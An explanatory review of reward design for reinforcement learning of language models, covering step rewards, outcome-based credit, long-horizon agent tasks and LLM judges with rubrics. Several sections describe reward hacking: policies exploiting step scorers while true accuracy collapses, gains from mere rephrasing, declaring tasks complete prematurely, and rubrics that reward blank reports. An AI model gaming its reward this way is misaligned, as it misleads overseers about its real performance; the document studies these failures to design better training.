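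The model used to measure progress still affects how fast the policy learns. Measuring progress under the policy itself adds nothing, because outcome training already credits each step, on average, with the change it makes to the policy's chance of success. Adding α times that change to the reward multiplies the average update by 1 + α without changing its direction. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress under a separate model, the *prover*, and add it to the outcome reward.

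A prover's success rate doesn't separate good steps from bad if the prover is so strong that it succeeds from almost anywhere, or so weak that it fails from almost anywhere. Suppose the policy has a 10% chance of success after one step and a 20% chance after a different one. If a prover gets K tries from each point and needs only one success, the pass@k formula gives its chance of success. With K = 4, the chances are 34% and 59%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 25. With K = 32, they are 97% and almost 100%, a gap of only 3 points. In tests where the scorer guided a search for solutions, K = 4 worked best.

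For reinforcement learning, Setlur and colleagues trained a scorer to predict the prover's progress and used it to train Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models became more than 6 percentage points more accurate than with outcome reward alone, and needed only about a fifth to a sixth as many training samples to reach the same accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter prover was the better choice for both models. Earlier automatic step scorers had improved accuracy by only 1% to 2%.

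The policies trained with progress rewards also kept more variety. Given 64 or more attempts per problem, the smaller outcome-trained model solved fewer problems than the model it started from, much as Yue and colleagues later found for RLVR. The model trained with progress rewards stayed more than 7 points ahead of the outcome-trained one at up to 128 attempts. Combined with a search guided by the scorer, it also solved problems that the starting model had failed in 256 attempts. Part of the lost coverage may therefore come from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. But this evidence comes from one team and small models, and it predates the large RLVR runs of 2025.

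### Step rewards learned from results

Progress rewards need many completions to train the scorer. *Implicit* step rewards avoid them by comparing two language models. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), which applies the idea to agents that take actions, gives the reward for a step as

r = β log (π_φ / π_ref)

Here π_φ is the probability that a trained scoring model gives to the step, π_ref is the probability from a reference model, and β is a constant. With β = 0.05, a step gets a reward of about +0.07 if π_φ is four times π_ref, and about −0.03 if π_φ is half of π_ref.

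The step rewards add up to a score for the whole attempt. Training adjusts the scoring model until these totals separate correct attempts from wrong ones, so no one has to label individual steps. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained such models on 33,000 mathematics instructions with eight solutions each. Like the OpenAI study, it tested how well the models selected solutions to MATH problems. Adding data with step labels brought no further improvement.

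PRIME, introduced by Cui and colleagues in 2025, brought implicit rewards into reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME updates the scoring model during training, using the policy's latest attempts and their outcome labels. It then combines the step rewards with the outcome reward. The baseline for each attempt is the average reward of the other attempts in its group, and PRIME does not divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does. If two of eight attempts pass, the outcome rewards after subtracting the baseline are 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86 for a pass and −2/7 ≈ −0.29 for a failure.

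Updating the step scorer matters because a fixed one becomes less accurate as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi attribute this finding to the PRIME study, and it fits what happened to Math-Shepherd's scorer after training. But PRIME still depends on the answer checker. If the checker wrongly rejects an unusual format, that error affects the outcome reward directly and the step rewards through the labels. PRIME is also limited to tasks with pass-or-fail outcomes.

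### When the step scorer becomes the reward

DeepSeek tried step scorers while developing R1 but left them out. Its report on the model explains that a single step is hard to define in general reasoning, and that it is hard to judge whether a step is correct because labels made by models may be poor and human labelling does not scale. The report also cites reward hacking and the resources needed for retraining. DeepSeek still considered step scorers useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but judged their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the resources they required.

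Experiments described by Gupta and Joshi support the worry about reward hacking. In one, Agrawal and colleagues used a step scorer's rating of the whole solution as the reward. The reward rose while true performance declined, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K then collapsed from 71.11% to 31.16%. The scorer replaced the answer check here, so the result is weak evidence about methods such as PRIME that keep the check and add step rewards.

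One policy trained with GRPO against a step scorer lost 43% of its reward gain when its responses were rephrased. If training had raised the average score by 0.10, then 0.043 of that gain would have come from the wording of the responses. The remaining 57% may not all reflect better reasoning, since a scorer can also have biases that rephrasing does not remove.

The way training combines step scores can make these errors worse. The standard method credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, usually discounted. Without the discount, if four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, the first is credited with 2.8. Adding two empty steps that the scorer rates at 0.9 raises this to 4.6. A method called PURE instead credits every step up to and including the worst one with the lowest score in the solution, here 0.2, and gives later steps no credit. Adding empty steps then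 does not raise the first step's credit, and high scores elsewhere cannot make up for a bad step. However, wrongly giving a sound step a very low score would do more damage under PURE than under the standard method.

*VeriGate* (2026) also warns against using step scorers as the main reward and proposes that a verifier control when step-level feedback enters GRPO. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should judge a step scorer by the policy it produces. Most existing scorers learn to match a label for each step, which makes them sensitive to labelling errors. The paper's method, PRISM, trains the scorer to contrast better steps with worse ones and adds difficult negative examples without new human labels. The paper's argument also applies to the earlier studies, because the best-known result for step labels measures how accurately a scorer picks solutions.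 That accuracy does not show how reliable the scorer will be once a policy trains against it.

### What outcome data can recover

In theory, results alone may contain most of the information that step rewards would provide. Suppose each attempt consists of two choices, first a or b and then c or d. The final scores are 1 for a then c, 0.5 for a then d, 0.5 for b then c, and 0 for b then d. Although no one has scored the individual choices, we can infer from the totals that choosing a over b adds 0.5 to the score, as does choosing c over d.

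Jia and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. They take attempts with only a total score, and fit a reward for each step so that the step rewards add up to the totals. They then use these rewards to label a second set of attempts and pass them to any training method that expects step rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in estimating a policy's value is at most a constant times

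H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts, and |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration. The coverage measure C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often the policy that produced the data did. Training on true step rewards also requires good coverage, so outcome data is harder to learn from only by a factor that grows as a power of H. That factor can still be large, because keeping this bound constant when H doubles takes eight times as many attempts.

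Surprisingly, coverage of individual actions is enough. Suppose that at each of 20 steps the new policy chooses some action twice as often as the old one did, whatever came before. The ratio for any single action is 2, but the ratio for a whole attempt can reach 2^20, or about a million. Earlier analyses suggested that learning from totals would depend on the whole-attempt ratio.

The proof assumes that the data were collected in advance from a fixed policy, whereas RLVR generates new attempts throughout training. Jia and colleagues leave that case to future work. The proof also assumes that the true step reward is among the functions the method can fit, and that the data cover whatever the new policy does.

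Coverage is the weak point for language models. In a board game, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so data about that position accumulates. When a model writes text, its situation at each token is everything written so far, so two solutions share a situation only if they are identical up to that point. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, in this case, coverage of actions amounts to coverage of whole attempts. The theorem still holds, but C can be so large that the guarantee is too loose to be useful for either kind of data. In practice, models generalise between similar texts, which may be why scorers trained on results learn to recognise good steps, but this is an empirical observation that the proof does not establish.

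*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) considers how much step labels help when training a verifier on a fixed number of examples. In its example of a legal assistant that reasons in 12 steps, step supervision needs 12 judgments per case, while outcome supervision needs only the final verdict. A fair comparison would have to account for this extra labeling.

The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, but human labels for validity need not fit this. The face-mask solution gets full marks for its answer, but a human labeller would mark one of its steps as wrong. Checking more final answers of the same kind would not reveal that mistake if the flawed reasoning kept producing the right number. Step labels, or a judge that reads the whole argument, are therefore most useful where the reasoning is the product, as in a written proof or an explanation for a student.

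## Rewarding steps or results in long agent tasks

Step rewards improved mathematical reasoning by single-digit margins over outcome rewards, and DeepSeek trained R1 without step rewards. But competition problems are short compared with agent tasks, and a competent model gets at least some of its attempts right. When a task takes fifty actions, successes can become so rare that outcome rewards provide little training signal.

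### How fast successes disappear

Suppose an agent takes the right action 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single wrong action ruins the task. It completes a task of n steps with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 7.7% for 50 steps. All eight attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − 0.077)⁸, or about 53%. Outcome-only GRPO therefore gets no learning signal from more than half of its groups.

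| Steps in the task | Success rate | Groups of eight with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | under 0.1% |
| 25 | 27.7% | 7% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 53% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95% |

The other groups are not very informative either. A failed 50-step attempt contains on average 2.7 wrong actions and about 47 right ones. In a group with one success, GRPO gives every token of the seven failures an advantage of −0.38, including the tokens of the right actions. GRPO still favors right actions overall, because every success consists entirely of them, but only after many attempts.

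Real agents can often read an error message and try again, so one wrong action doesn't necessarily ruin the run. The calculation therefore fits better if a "step" means a sub-goal the agent must reach, such as finding the right customer record, rather than a single click.

### The signal-to-noise theorem

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*. Each training update uses a sample of attempts to estimate how to change the model's parameters. The *signal-to-noise ratio* of the estimate is the size of its average divided by its standard deviation. At a ratio of 0.1 per attempt, it takes about 100 attempts for the average to stand out from the noise.

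For a task with n sub-goals, each reached with probability p, the ratio under an outcome reward is proportional to

p^(n/2)

The square root arises because only successful attempts contribute to the estimate. If a share q = pⁿ of attempts succeed, the estimate's average shrinks in proportion to q, but its standard deviation shrinks only in proportion to √q, so the ratio of average to standard deviation shrinks in proportion to √q. With p at 0.95, going from 50 sub-goals to 100 cuts this ratio by a factor of 3.6, so training needs about 13 times as many attempts for the same precision.

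Partial credit for the whole attempt, equal to the fraction of sub-goals reached, slows the ratio's decline to 1/√n. If each turn instead gets credit for the sub-goals reached in that turn, the ratio stays roughly constant when every sub-goal depends on the one before, and grows as √n when the sub-goals are independent. Turn-level credit does better because luck in one turn no longer adds noise to the credit for another.

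The proof assumes that p is fixed and the same for every sub-goal, that the policy works on one sub-goal per turn, and that every sub-goal is necessary. It also treats each turn's contribution to the update as independent of the others, although a real agent may misread the task at the start and get every later turn wrong. The advantage of turn-level credit also depends on how the sub-goals are connected. When many sub-goals become reachable only after one long chain, turn-level credit can be no better than partial credit for the whole attempt. The proof covers a plain policy gradient, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar exponential decline in a simpler model, so the result does not depend on this one proof.

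To test the idea, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM-Infinite, a generator of arithmetic word problems of adjustable length. Their method, progressive point matching, uses a list of the intermediate results in a reference solution. After each quarter of an attempt's text, a judge model counts how many of these results the attempt has reached so far. The reward for each quarter is the increase in that count. The table gives success rates after 400 million training tokens, grouped by the number of steps between the given facts and the answer.

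| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical consistency of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Results reached, credited to the whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Results reached, credited to each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

The answer check was slightly better than segment-level credit at 8 steps, but at 16 steps segment-level credit led to nearly five times as many correct answers. Rewarding logical consistency did poorly at every length, probably because a step can be valid without bringing the answer closer. On ordinary competition problems, the differences were small and inconsistent. Progressive point matching scored 53.5% on the 2025 AIME, below the 56.0% for outcome-only GRPO, but led by 2.5 points on another contest.

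The method needs a reference solution for every task. The alternatives below get information about individual steps from other sources.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

GiGPO, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares the actions taken when several attempts at one task reach the same state. Suppose five of eight shopping attempts arrive at the same page of search results. Three open the first result and eventually fail, while two open the second and succeed. The average outcome from that page is 0.4, so opening the second result scores 0.6 above average and opening the first scores 0.4 below. GiGPO adds this comparison to the usual one between whole attempts, without needing an extra model or a new verifier.

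Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProCredit* that all of this information still comes from final success. If all eight attempts fail, the actions taken from the shared page all get the same score. The method also depends on attempts reaching the same state, which is common in a small text game but much rarer in a command-line terminal, where every earlier command may have changed a file.

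Other methods compare actions from the same turn of different attempts, which always provides a comparison, but a less exact one. At turn seven, the agent may be logging in on one attempt and checking a finished order on another, so the difference in score partly reflects how far it has got in each.

### Judging an action by its consequences

The observation that follows an action often reveals whether it worked. A bad command produces an error message, and a dissatisfied user repeats the question. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a judge model reads each action together with the next observation and votes +1, 0 or −1. For general agent tasks, the reward for a step is

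o + (r₁ + … + r_m)/m

where o is the outcome reward and r₁ to r_m are m independent votes. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, a step with votes of +1, +1 and −1 earns 0.33 in a failed run and 1.33 in a successful one. A step that all three votes reject earns −1 or 0. A good step in a failed run can therefore score higher than a bad step in a successful run, which an outcome reward alone never allows.

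Some observations also show what the agent should have done. If a user replies that it should have checked a file first, the judge turns the reply into a short hint. The model then recalculates the probability of each token with the hint in its prompt, and training moves the original policy towards those probabilities. Wang and colleagues tested this in simulations with three users who shared a model. Matching the users' preferences took 10.3 sessions on average with votes and hints together, and 14.1 with votes alone. Hints alone took 29.7 sessions because many replies contain no usable hint.

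The next observation is weaker evidence of whether an action was right when the wrong action can still execute successfully. For example, booking a flight for the wrong date still produces a confirmation page.

### Measuring progress with the task's own checks

A progress score measures how far the agent has come on the task as a whole. AgentPRM, which Xi and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model to estimate this score, an approach similar to the progress rewards used in mathematics. Many agent tasks already come with a set of checks on the final state, and in ProCredit, Ma and colleagues run these checks after every turn during training instead of estimating progress.

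Progress Φ is the fraction of checks that pass. A turn's reward is 0.5 times the change in Φ, so a turn that undoes earlier work has a negative reward. An attempt's score is its outcome reward plus the sum of its turn rewards. In one example, the agent must move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and disable the alarms named Gym and Work. In attempt A, the agent only reads the list of alarms and declares the task complete. In attempt B, it moves the wake-up alarm and disables Gym but forgets Work. In attempt C, it makes all three changes.

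Attempts A, B and C receive outcome rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so outcome-only GRPO treats A and B alike. ProCredit scores them 0, 0.33 and 1.5, which gives advantages of −0.78, −0.35 and +1.13. It then adds a second advantage that distinguishes the turns within each attempt, using the outcome plus the progress still to come. In B, the combined advantage is −0.69 for moving the alarm, −0.85 for disabling Gym and −1.02 for declaring completion too early. Training discourages all of B's turns because C did better, but the early declaration most. If the group contained only A and B, outcome-only GRPO would provide no training signal, but ProCredit would still favour B.

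Such cases were common in training on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. Among groups in which every attempt failed, the attempts made different amounts of progress in 54.9% of groups for a 4-billion-parameter model and 38.6% for a 9-billion-parameter model.

Crediting individual turns mattered more than giving partial credit for the whole attempt. When Ma and colleagues added final progress to the score of the whole attempt but dropped the turn-level advantage, the 4-billion-parameter model completed 65.4% of test tasks, compared with 66.3% for plain GRPO and 71.5% for full ProCredit.

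They also found that *discounting*, a standard way to make later rewards count for less, can hurt performance in long tasks. At a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, the first action of a successful 50-turn run gets only 8% of the credit for the outcome, while the first action of a 10-turn run gets 63%, so the policy learns to finish early. Discounting made the 9-billion-parameter model's runs 20% shorter than those of GRPO and lowered its completion rate from 78.2% to 68.2%. Most of the loss was on medium and hard tasks, where the missing turns had been useful.

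ProCredit needs access to the environment's state, and it needs checks that the agent can pass one at a time. If all the checks pass together on the last turn, it has no progress to credit to earlier turns. Gaps in the checks, such as AppWorld's failure to count duplicate payment requests, also carry over to the progress score.

### Critiques of the whole run

A model can also read a finished run and explain what went wrong. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, trained Agent-RRM to write an analysis, a short critique and a score between 0 and 1, without seeing the correct answer. Its training examples came from a larger language model, so it may miss the same errors that model misses.

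They used its output in two ways. The first adds 0.3 times the score to the reward for a correct final answer. Two failed runs can then have different rewards, but every token within a run still gets the same advantage. The second also gives the critique to the agent, which tries the task again. GRPO compares the first and second attempts in a single group, so a revision that fixes the problem gets a high advantage. After training, the agent works without critiques.

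On the text questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that search and use tools, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 34.0% with the answer check alone, 36.9% with the added score and 43.7% with critiques as well. The version with critiques also trained on twice as many attempts as the score-only version, so its larger gain could come from the content of the critiques, the extra practice or both. Showing critiques to the original model without any further training raised its GAIA score from 21.4% to 25.2%.

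On two other benchmarks, performance was best when the weight on the score was between 0.2 and 0.4, and it declined slightly at 0.5.

### Checking moves and evidence by rule

Yuan and colleagues used programs instead of judge models to check intermediate steps in three games. In Sudoku, the program compares each digit with the puzzle's unique solution. In Minesweeper, it calculates the probability of a mine in every hidden cell. It accepts a reveal only where that probability is lowest, and a flag only where a mine is certain. In tic-tac-toe, it simulates many games from the current position and accepts only the move with the best estimated result. Each accepted move earns a reward of 1, even if the agent goes on to lose the game.

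Qwen3-4B solved 56.3% of Sudoku puzzles after this training and 48.4% after training on outcomes. It solved only 34.7% when the step rewards came from sampled completions, as in Math-Shepherd, so training with unreliable step rewards worked less well than training on outcomes alone.

In the tic-tac-toe experiment, the benefit of training depended on the checker's accuracy. Against a strong opponent, where a perfect player would average 0, the untrained model averaged −0.31 when moving first. Training with a checker that used 10,000 simulated games per move raised this to −0.09, compared with −0.18 for outcome rewards. With only 100 simulations, the checker approved too many bad moves and the average fell to −0.48. The model's average on seven general reasoning benchmarks also fell, from 60.9% to 58.5%. Yuan and colleagues prove that the bias in an update is at most proportional to the share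 of moves that the checker misjudges. The bias is therefore small when the checker is nearly perfect, but a poor checker can still make the model worse than it was before training.

Few practical tasks have a known best action at every step, but many produce evidence that a program can check. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses such evidence in question answering, code, image and mathematics tasks. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, the agent must attach a certificate to its later searches and to its answer. The certificate names a passage, quotes a sentence from it and states which search or answer the sentence supports. A program checks that the sentence appears in the passage and that the search or answer named in the certificate matches the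 agent's own. It does not check whether the evidence is relevant to the question.

The verifier is "plug-and-play" because the training code receives only a list of steps and scores, so developers can replace one set of checks with another. The reward for step t is

r_t = w × E × [t is the last step] + (1 − w) × p_t

E is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, the bracket is 1 on the last step and 0 before it, and p_t is the process score of step t. The process scores of a run add up to P, which is at most 1. The total reward for the run is therefore wE + (1 − w)P.

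Suppose two runs each consist of two searches and an answer, and both answers are wrong, so E is 0 for both. The first search needs no certificate. The second search and the answer each have two checks, and each check is worth 0.25. Run A passes both checks on its second search and one on its answer. Run B passes one check on its second search and none on its answer. With w = 0.5, the rewards are as follows.

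| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Run B | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |

An outcome reward gives both runs 0. With step rewards, each step's advantage depends on the rewards from that step onwards. For step 1, these are 0.375 for A and 0.125 for B. Their mean is 0.25 and their sample standard deviation is 0.177, so A's advantage is +0.71 and B's is −0.71. Steps 2 and 3 give the same advantages.

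A weakness of this rule is that two unequal values always get advantages of +0.71 and −0.71, however small the gap. When the outcomes are equal, the weight w has practically no effect, because it scales the differences and the standard deviation alike. If all attempts are correct, a trivial difference in certificates can therefore produce a full-sized update. The experiments used four attempts per question, which makes the advantages less uniform but does not remove the problem.

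Xu and colleagues trained using only the outcome for the first 50 updates, then drew w at random between 0 and 1 for each group of attempts.

### When added rewards change the goal

A policy that maximises outcome plus step rewards may not be the one that completes the task most often. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a condition under which the best policy stays the same, known as *potential-based reward shaping*. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each step the reward

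γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, the additions cancel along the run, leaving the potential of the last state minus that of the first. If every final state has a potential of zero, the total is the same for all attempts from a given start. The step rewards then cannot change which policy is best.

As with the progress rewards in mathematics, an agent gains no net reward from a detour. If the right product page has a potential of 0.1, an agent that leaves it loses 0.1 and regains that only by returning. Rewards for approved actions, such as the votes in OpenClaw-RL, don't cancel out this way, so a policy may learn to repeat actions that look sensible but achieve nothing.

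However, if potential-based shaping gives every final state a potential of zero, all failed runs again receive the same total reward, and comparing whole attempts cannot distinguish between them. ProCredit therefore lets failed runs keep credit for the progress they made. Ma and colleagues prove that a success still always scores higher than a failure, and that the best policy is unchanged if some policy can complete the task every time. Progressive point matching makes the same assumption. It also credits every intermediate result once an attempt reaches the goal, so an agent loses no reward by taking a shortcut.

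If no policy can succeed every time, consistent partial progress may earn more reward than occasional success. For example, with ProCredit's settings, a risky strategy that completes a task in 20% of attempts and otherwise passes no checks would average 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30. A cautious strategy that always passes 80% of the checks but never finishes would score 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The cautious strategy therefore scores higher under ProCredit, although the risky one would score higher under an outcome reward.

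The plug-and-play verifier can rank a failure above a success for the same question. A wrong answer with a process score of 0.75 earns more than a correct one with 0.25 whenever the outcome weight w is below one third, which happens in about a third of groups after the first 50 updates. Averaged over all values of w, the correct run still earns more, at 0.625 versus 0.375. Training also needs the outcome reward. With process rewards alone, Qwen3.5-4B scored 47.3% on HotpotQA, barely above the untrained model's 46.8%, even though this version checked the evidence against human annotations.

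Even when the best policy is unchanged, training may not find it. Fu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems it had never solved in 16 attempts. It learned to guess early when each attempt was limited to 8,000 tokens. With a limit of 4,000, which was too short to solve any of the problems, the only rewards came from intermediate results, and the model later did better when allowed 16,000 tokens. The researchers suggest that the chance of occasionally succeeding within the 8,000-token limit had encouraged guessing.

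### How large the gains are

The table compares each method with the outcome-only baseline from the same experiments. For ProCredit, the baseline is the best of four outcome-only methods.

| Method | Model | Task | Outcome only | With added signal | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw-RL | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | AIME 2024 with tools | 19% | 25% | 6 |
| OpenClaw-RL | Qwen3VL-8B | OSWorld-Verified | 31% | 33% | 2 |
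| ProCredit | Qwen3.5-4B | AppWorld | 67.46% | 71.53% | 4.07 |
| ProCredit | Qwen3.5-35B | AppWorld | 78.45% | 78.65% | 0.20 |
| Agent-RRM, score only | Qwen3-8B | GAIA, text | 34.0% | 36.9% | 2.9 |
| Agent-RRM, score and critiques | Qwen3-8B | GAIA, text | 34.0% | 43.7% | 9.7 |
| Verifiable process rewards | Qwen3-4B | Sudoku | 48.43% | 56.25% | 7.82 |
| Plug-and-play verifier | Qwen3.5-4B | HotpotQA | 57.73% | 60.18% | 2.45 |
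| Plug-and-play verifier | Qwen3.5-9B | HotpotQA | 63.20% | 66.67% | 3.47 |

The AppWorld results are the most informative about length, because successful policies there often needed 20 to 30 turns. They are averages over three training runs, and the runs varied widely. The strongest baseline at 4 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 5.6 points, so the 4-point gain is only suggestive. At 35 billion parameters, ProCredit gained almost nothing on these tasks, although it led by 1.4 points on a harder set. Ma and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to larger models having fewer groups in which every attempt fails. If so, the benefit depends on how hard the tasks are for the model being trained, and harder tasks might restore it.

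HotpotQA has 7,405 validation questions, so a gain of 2.45 points corresponds to about 180 more correct answers. Chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain that gain, but Xu and colleagues list only one random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Using a language model to judge the steps scored lower than using the rules, at 58.28%. On mathematics with images, the judge scored higher, at 35.20% compared with 34.54% for the rules. The rules confirm that the agent cropped a real part of the image, but not that it understood what the crop showed.

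Although the paper's title includes "long-horizon", its HotpotQA runs had at most four steps. At 95% success per step, an agent would complete four steps 81% of the time, so the exponential loss of signal can hardly explain the improvement on HotpotQA. Practice in citing evidence may explain more of it. OpenClaw-RL's desktop agent had up to 30 steps, but its test used the same tasks as its training, so its 2-point gain does not show that the skill carries over to new tasks.

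All of these models are far smaller than the leading agents of late 2026, and none of the experiments covers runs with hundreds of actions. The horizon theorem predicts that step rewards would matter most in runs that long, but it assumes correct sub-goal checks. Longer runs also give a policy more opportunities to exploit an incorrect check.

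## Language models as judges of work that has no answer key

Most of the rewards described so far depend on something that exists before the attempt, such as a final number, a set of tests or a list of sub-goals. A research report, medical advice or a proof in ordinary language can be right in too many ways to be checked like this. Developers therefore have another language model read the work, and they use its judgment as the reward.

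### Turning an opinion into a number

The oldest design is the *scalar reward model*, a network that reads a response and outputs one number with no explanation. Developers train it on human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. If two responses score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. A developer can also skip this training and ask a chatbot to rate each response from 1 to 10.

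A *generative reward model* writes a critique before it gives a score. In the critique, it can recompute a figure or test an argument. Its instructions are ordinary text, so a developer can change the grading standard without retraining the model.

Some qualities are easier to compare than to score. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) have a judge read two attempts together and score each from 0 to 10. The judge reads every pair in both orders, because the order can influence the scores. A group of eight attempts needs 56 readings, and each attempt's reward is the average of its 14 scores. Another version needs only 14 readings because it picks one attempt at random and compares the other seven with it.

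They tested these options by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on 1,000 chat prompts, using the same model as the judge. Other models then compared the trained model's replies with those of a reference model. The table shows how often the trained model's replies won on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length, and on two parts of ArenaHard 2.0, a similar but harder test.

| What the judge read at once | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing |
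|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.5% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| One attempt | 40.1% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| Pairs that share one attempt | 41.0% | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| All pairs | 43.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Groups of three | 42.0% | 10.1% | 13.1% |

On the hard prompts, only comparing all pairs or groups of three improved on the untrained model.

### A rubric for a research report

A rubric replaces the overall impression with a list of smaller questions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common way to score one. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for a fault. A judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and the reward is

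(weights of positive criteria met + sizes of the weights of faults avoided) / (sum of the sizes of all weights)

Suppose a city wants a report on replacing its diesel buses with electric ones. The policy writes four reports, and report C is blank.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the lifetime cost per bus | +5 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Compares two cities that have switched | +3 | yes | no | no | no |
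| Explains how cold weather affects range | +2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Cites a source that does not support the claim | −5 | yes | no | no | yes |
| **Reward** | | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| **GRPO advantage** | | +0.69 | +1.20 | −0.57 | −1.33 |

Report A meets every positive criterion but misuses a source, so it scores (5 + 3 + 2)/15 = 10/15. Report B leaves out the comparison of cities but cites its sources correctly, so it gets the highest score, (5 + 2 + 5)/15 = 12/15. The blank report earns 5/15 because it doesn't misuse a source, which is more than Report D gets for a weak but genuine attempt. If most of the policy's attempts looked like D, training on this rubric would teach it to write nothing. Giving blank reports zero would fix that.

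The score on the last criterion also depends heavily on what the judge can see. A judge that reads the report but not the source could easily miss the fault in A and give it full marks.

### Rubrics in medicine and science

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Larger models used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question. GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen's responses in one of two ways. In *explicit* aggregation, it judged each criterion separately, and a formula added up the weights of the criteria that were met, as in the bus example. In *implicit* aggregation, it read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10.

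Implicit aggregation did best overall. Compared with a judge that scored responses without a rubric, it improved results by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond. HealthBench contains 5,000 clinical conversations with detailed rubrics written by physicians. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as conciseness, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 held-out prompts, which let them compare model-written rubrics with the physicians' rubrics.

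| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Score from the judge alone | 23.9% |
| Score from the judge, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the gain came from showing the judge the reference answer, which added 7.8 points. Turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method clearly beat the judge that saw the reference answer, but the difference was only 0.3 points. The physicians' rubrics did about as well as the best model-written ones, so models may be able to do much of the rubric writing where good reference answers exist.

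GPT-4o-mini also scored the tests, so a policy that had adapted to this particular judge's scoring would look better than it was. GPQA Diamond avoids this problem because it has fixed answers, and the gain there was much smaller.

Gunjal and colleagues tested how well judges agree with medical experts. They took practitioner-approved answers to about 3,000 HealthBench prompts, made an altered version of each, and counted how often a judge scored the approved answer higher. Judges of every size did so more often with rubrics, and small judges improved most. But the test measures whether a judge detects deliberate changes, so a judge could pass it and still disagree with physicians about whether an ordinary response meets a given criterion.

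### Rubrics that change

A fixed rubric provides no training signal once all attempts in a group meet every criterion. *Open Rubric System* (2026) instead compares responses in pairs using criteria adapted to them, and an explicit *meta-rubric* governs the judge's reasoning. But when a rubric changes, a reward of 0.8 late in training may not mean the same thing as it did at the start, so developers need a separate, fixed test to measure progress.

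Criteria can also come from outside the judge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a method called QuRL that draws criteria for each question from web pages. It also cites work in which programs checked closed questions and rubrics scored open ones, and combining the two rewards worked better than using either alone. Rubrics can help even where an answer key exists, because they can penalise faulty steps that an answer checker does not check.

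### Training the judge on the policy's own answers

Aggarwal and colleagues call their method RLLM, for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model. In the first stage, the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, generates 16 answers to each of a set of difficult problems, and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B labels them as correct or incorrect. A 32-billion-parameter judge then trains on 18,774 of these answers, earning a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matches the label. In the second stage, the judge's scores become the reward for the policy.

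The main experiment used 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers are too complicated for a rule-based checker to grade. During the second stage, the judge saw no reference answers. The table gives the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics contests and its accuracy on a set of physics problems.

| Source of the reward | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2% | 15.6% |
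| Best of three scalar reward models | 36.1% | 16.2% |
| 1.7B judge, prompted only | 38.8% | 17.8% |
| 120B judge, prompted only | 41.3% | 16.4% |
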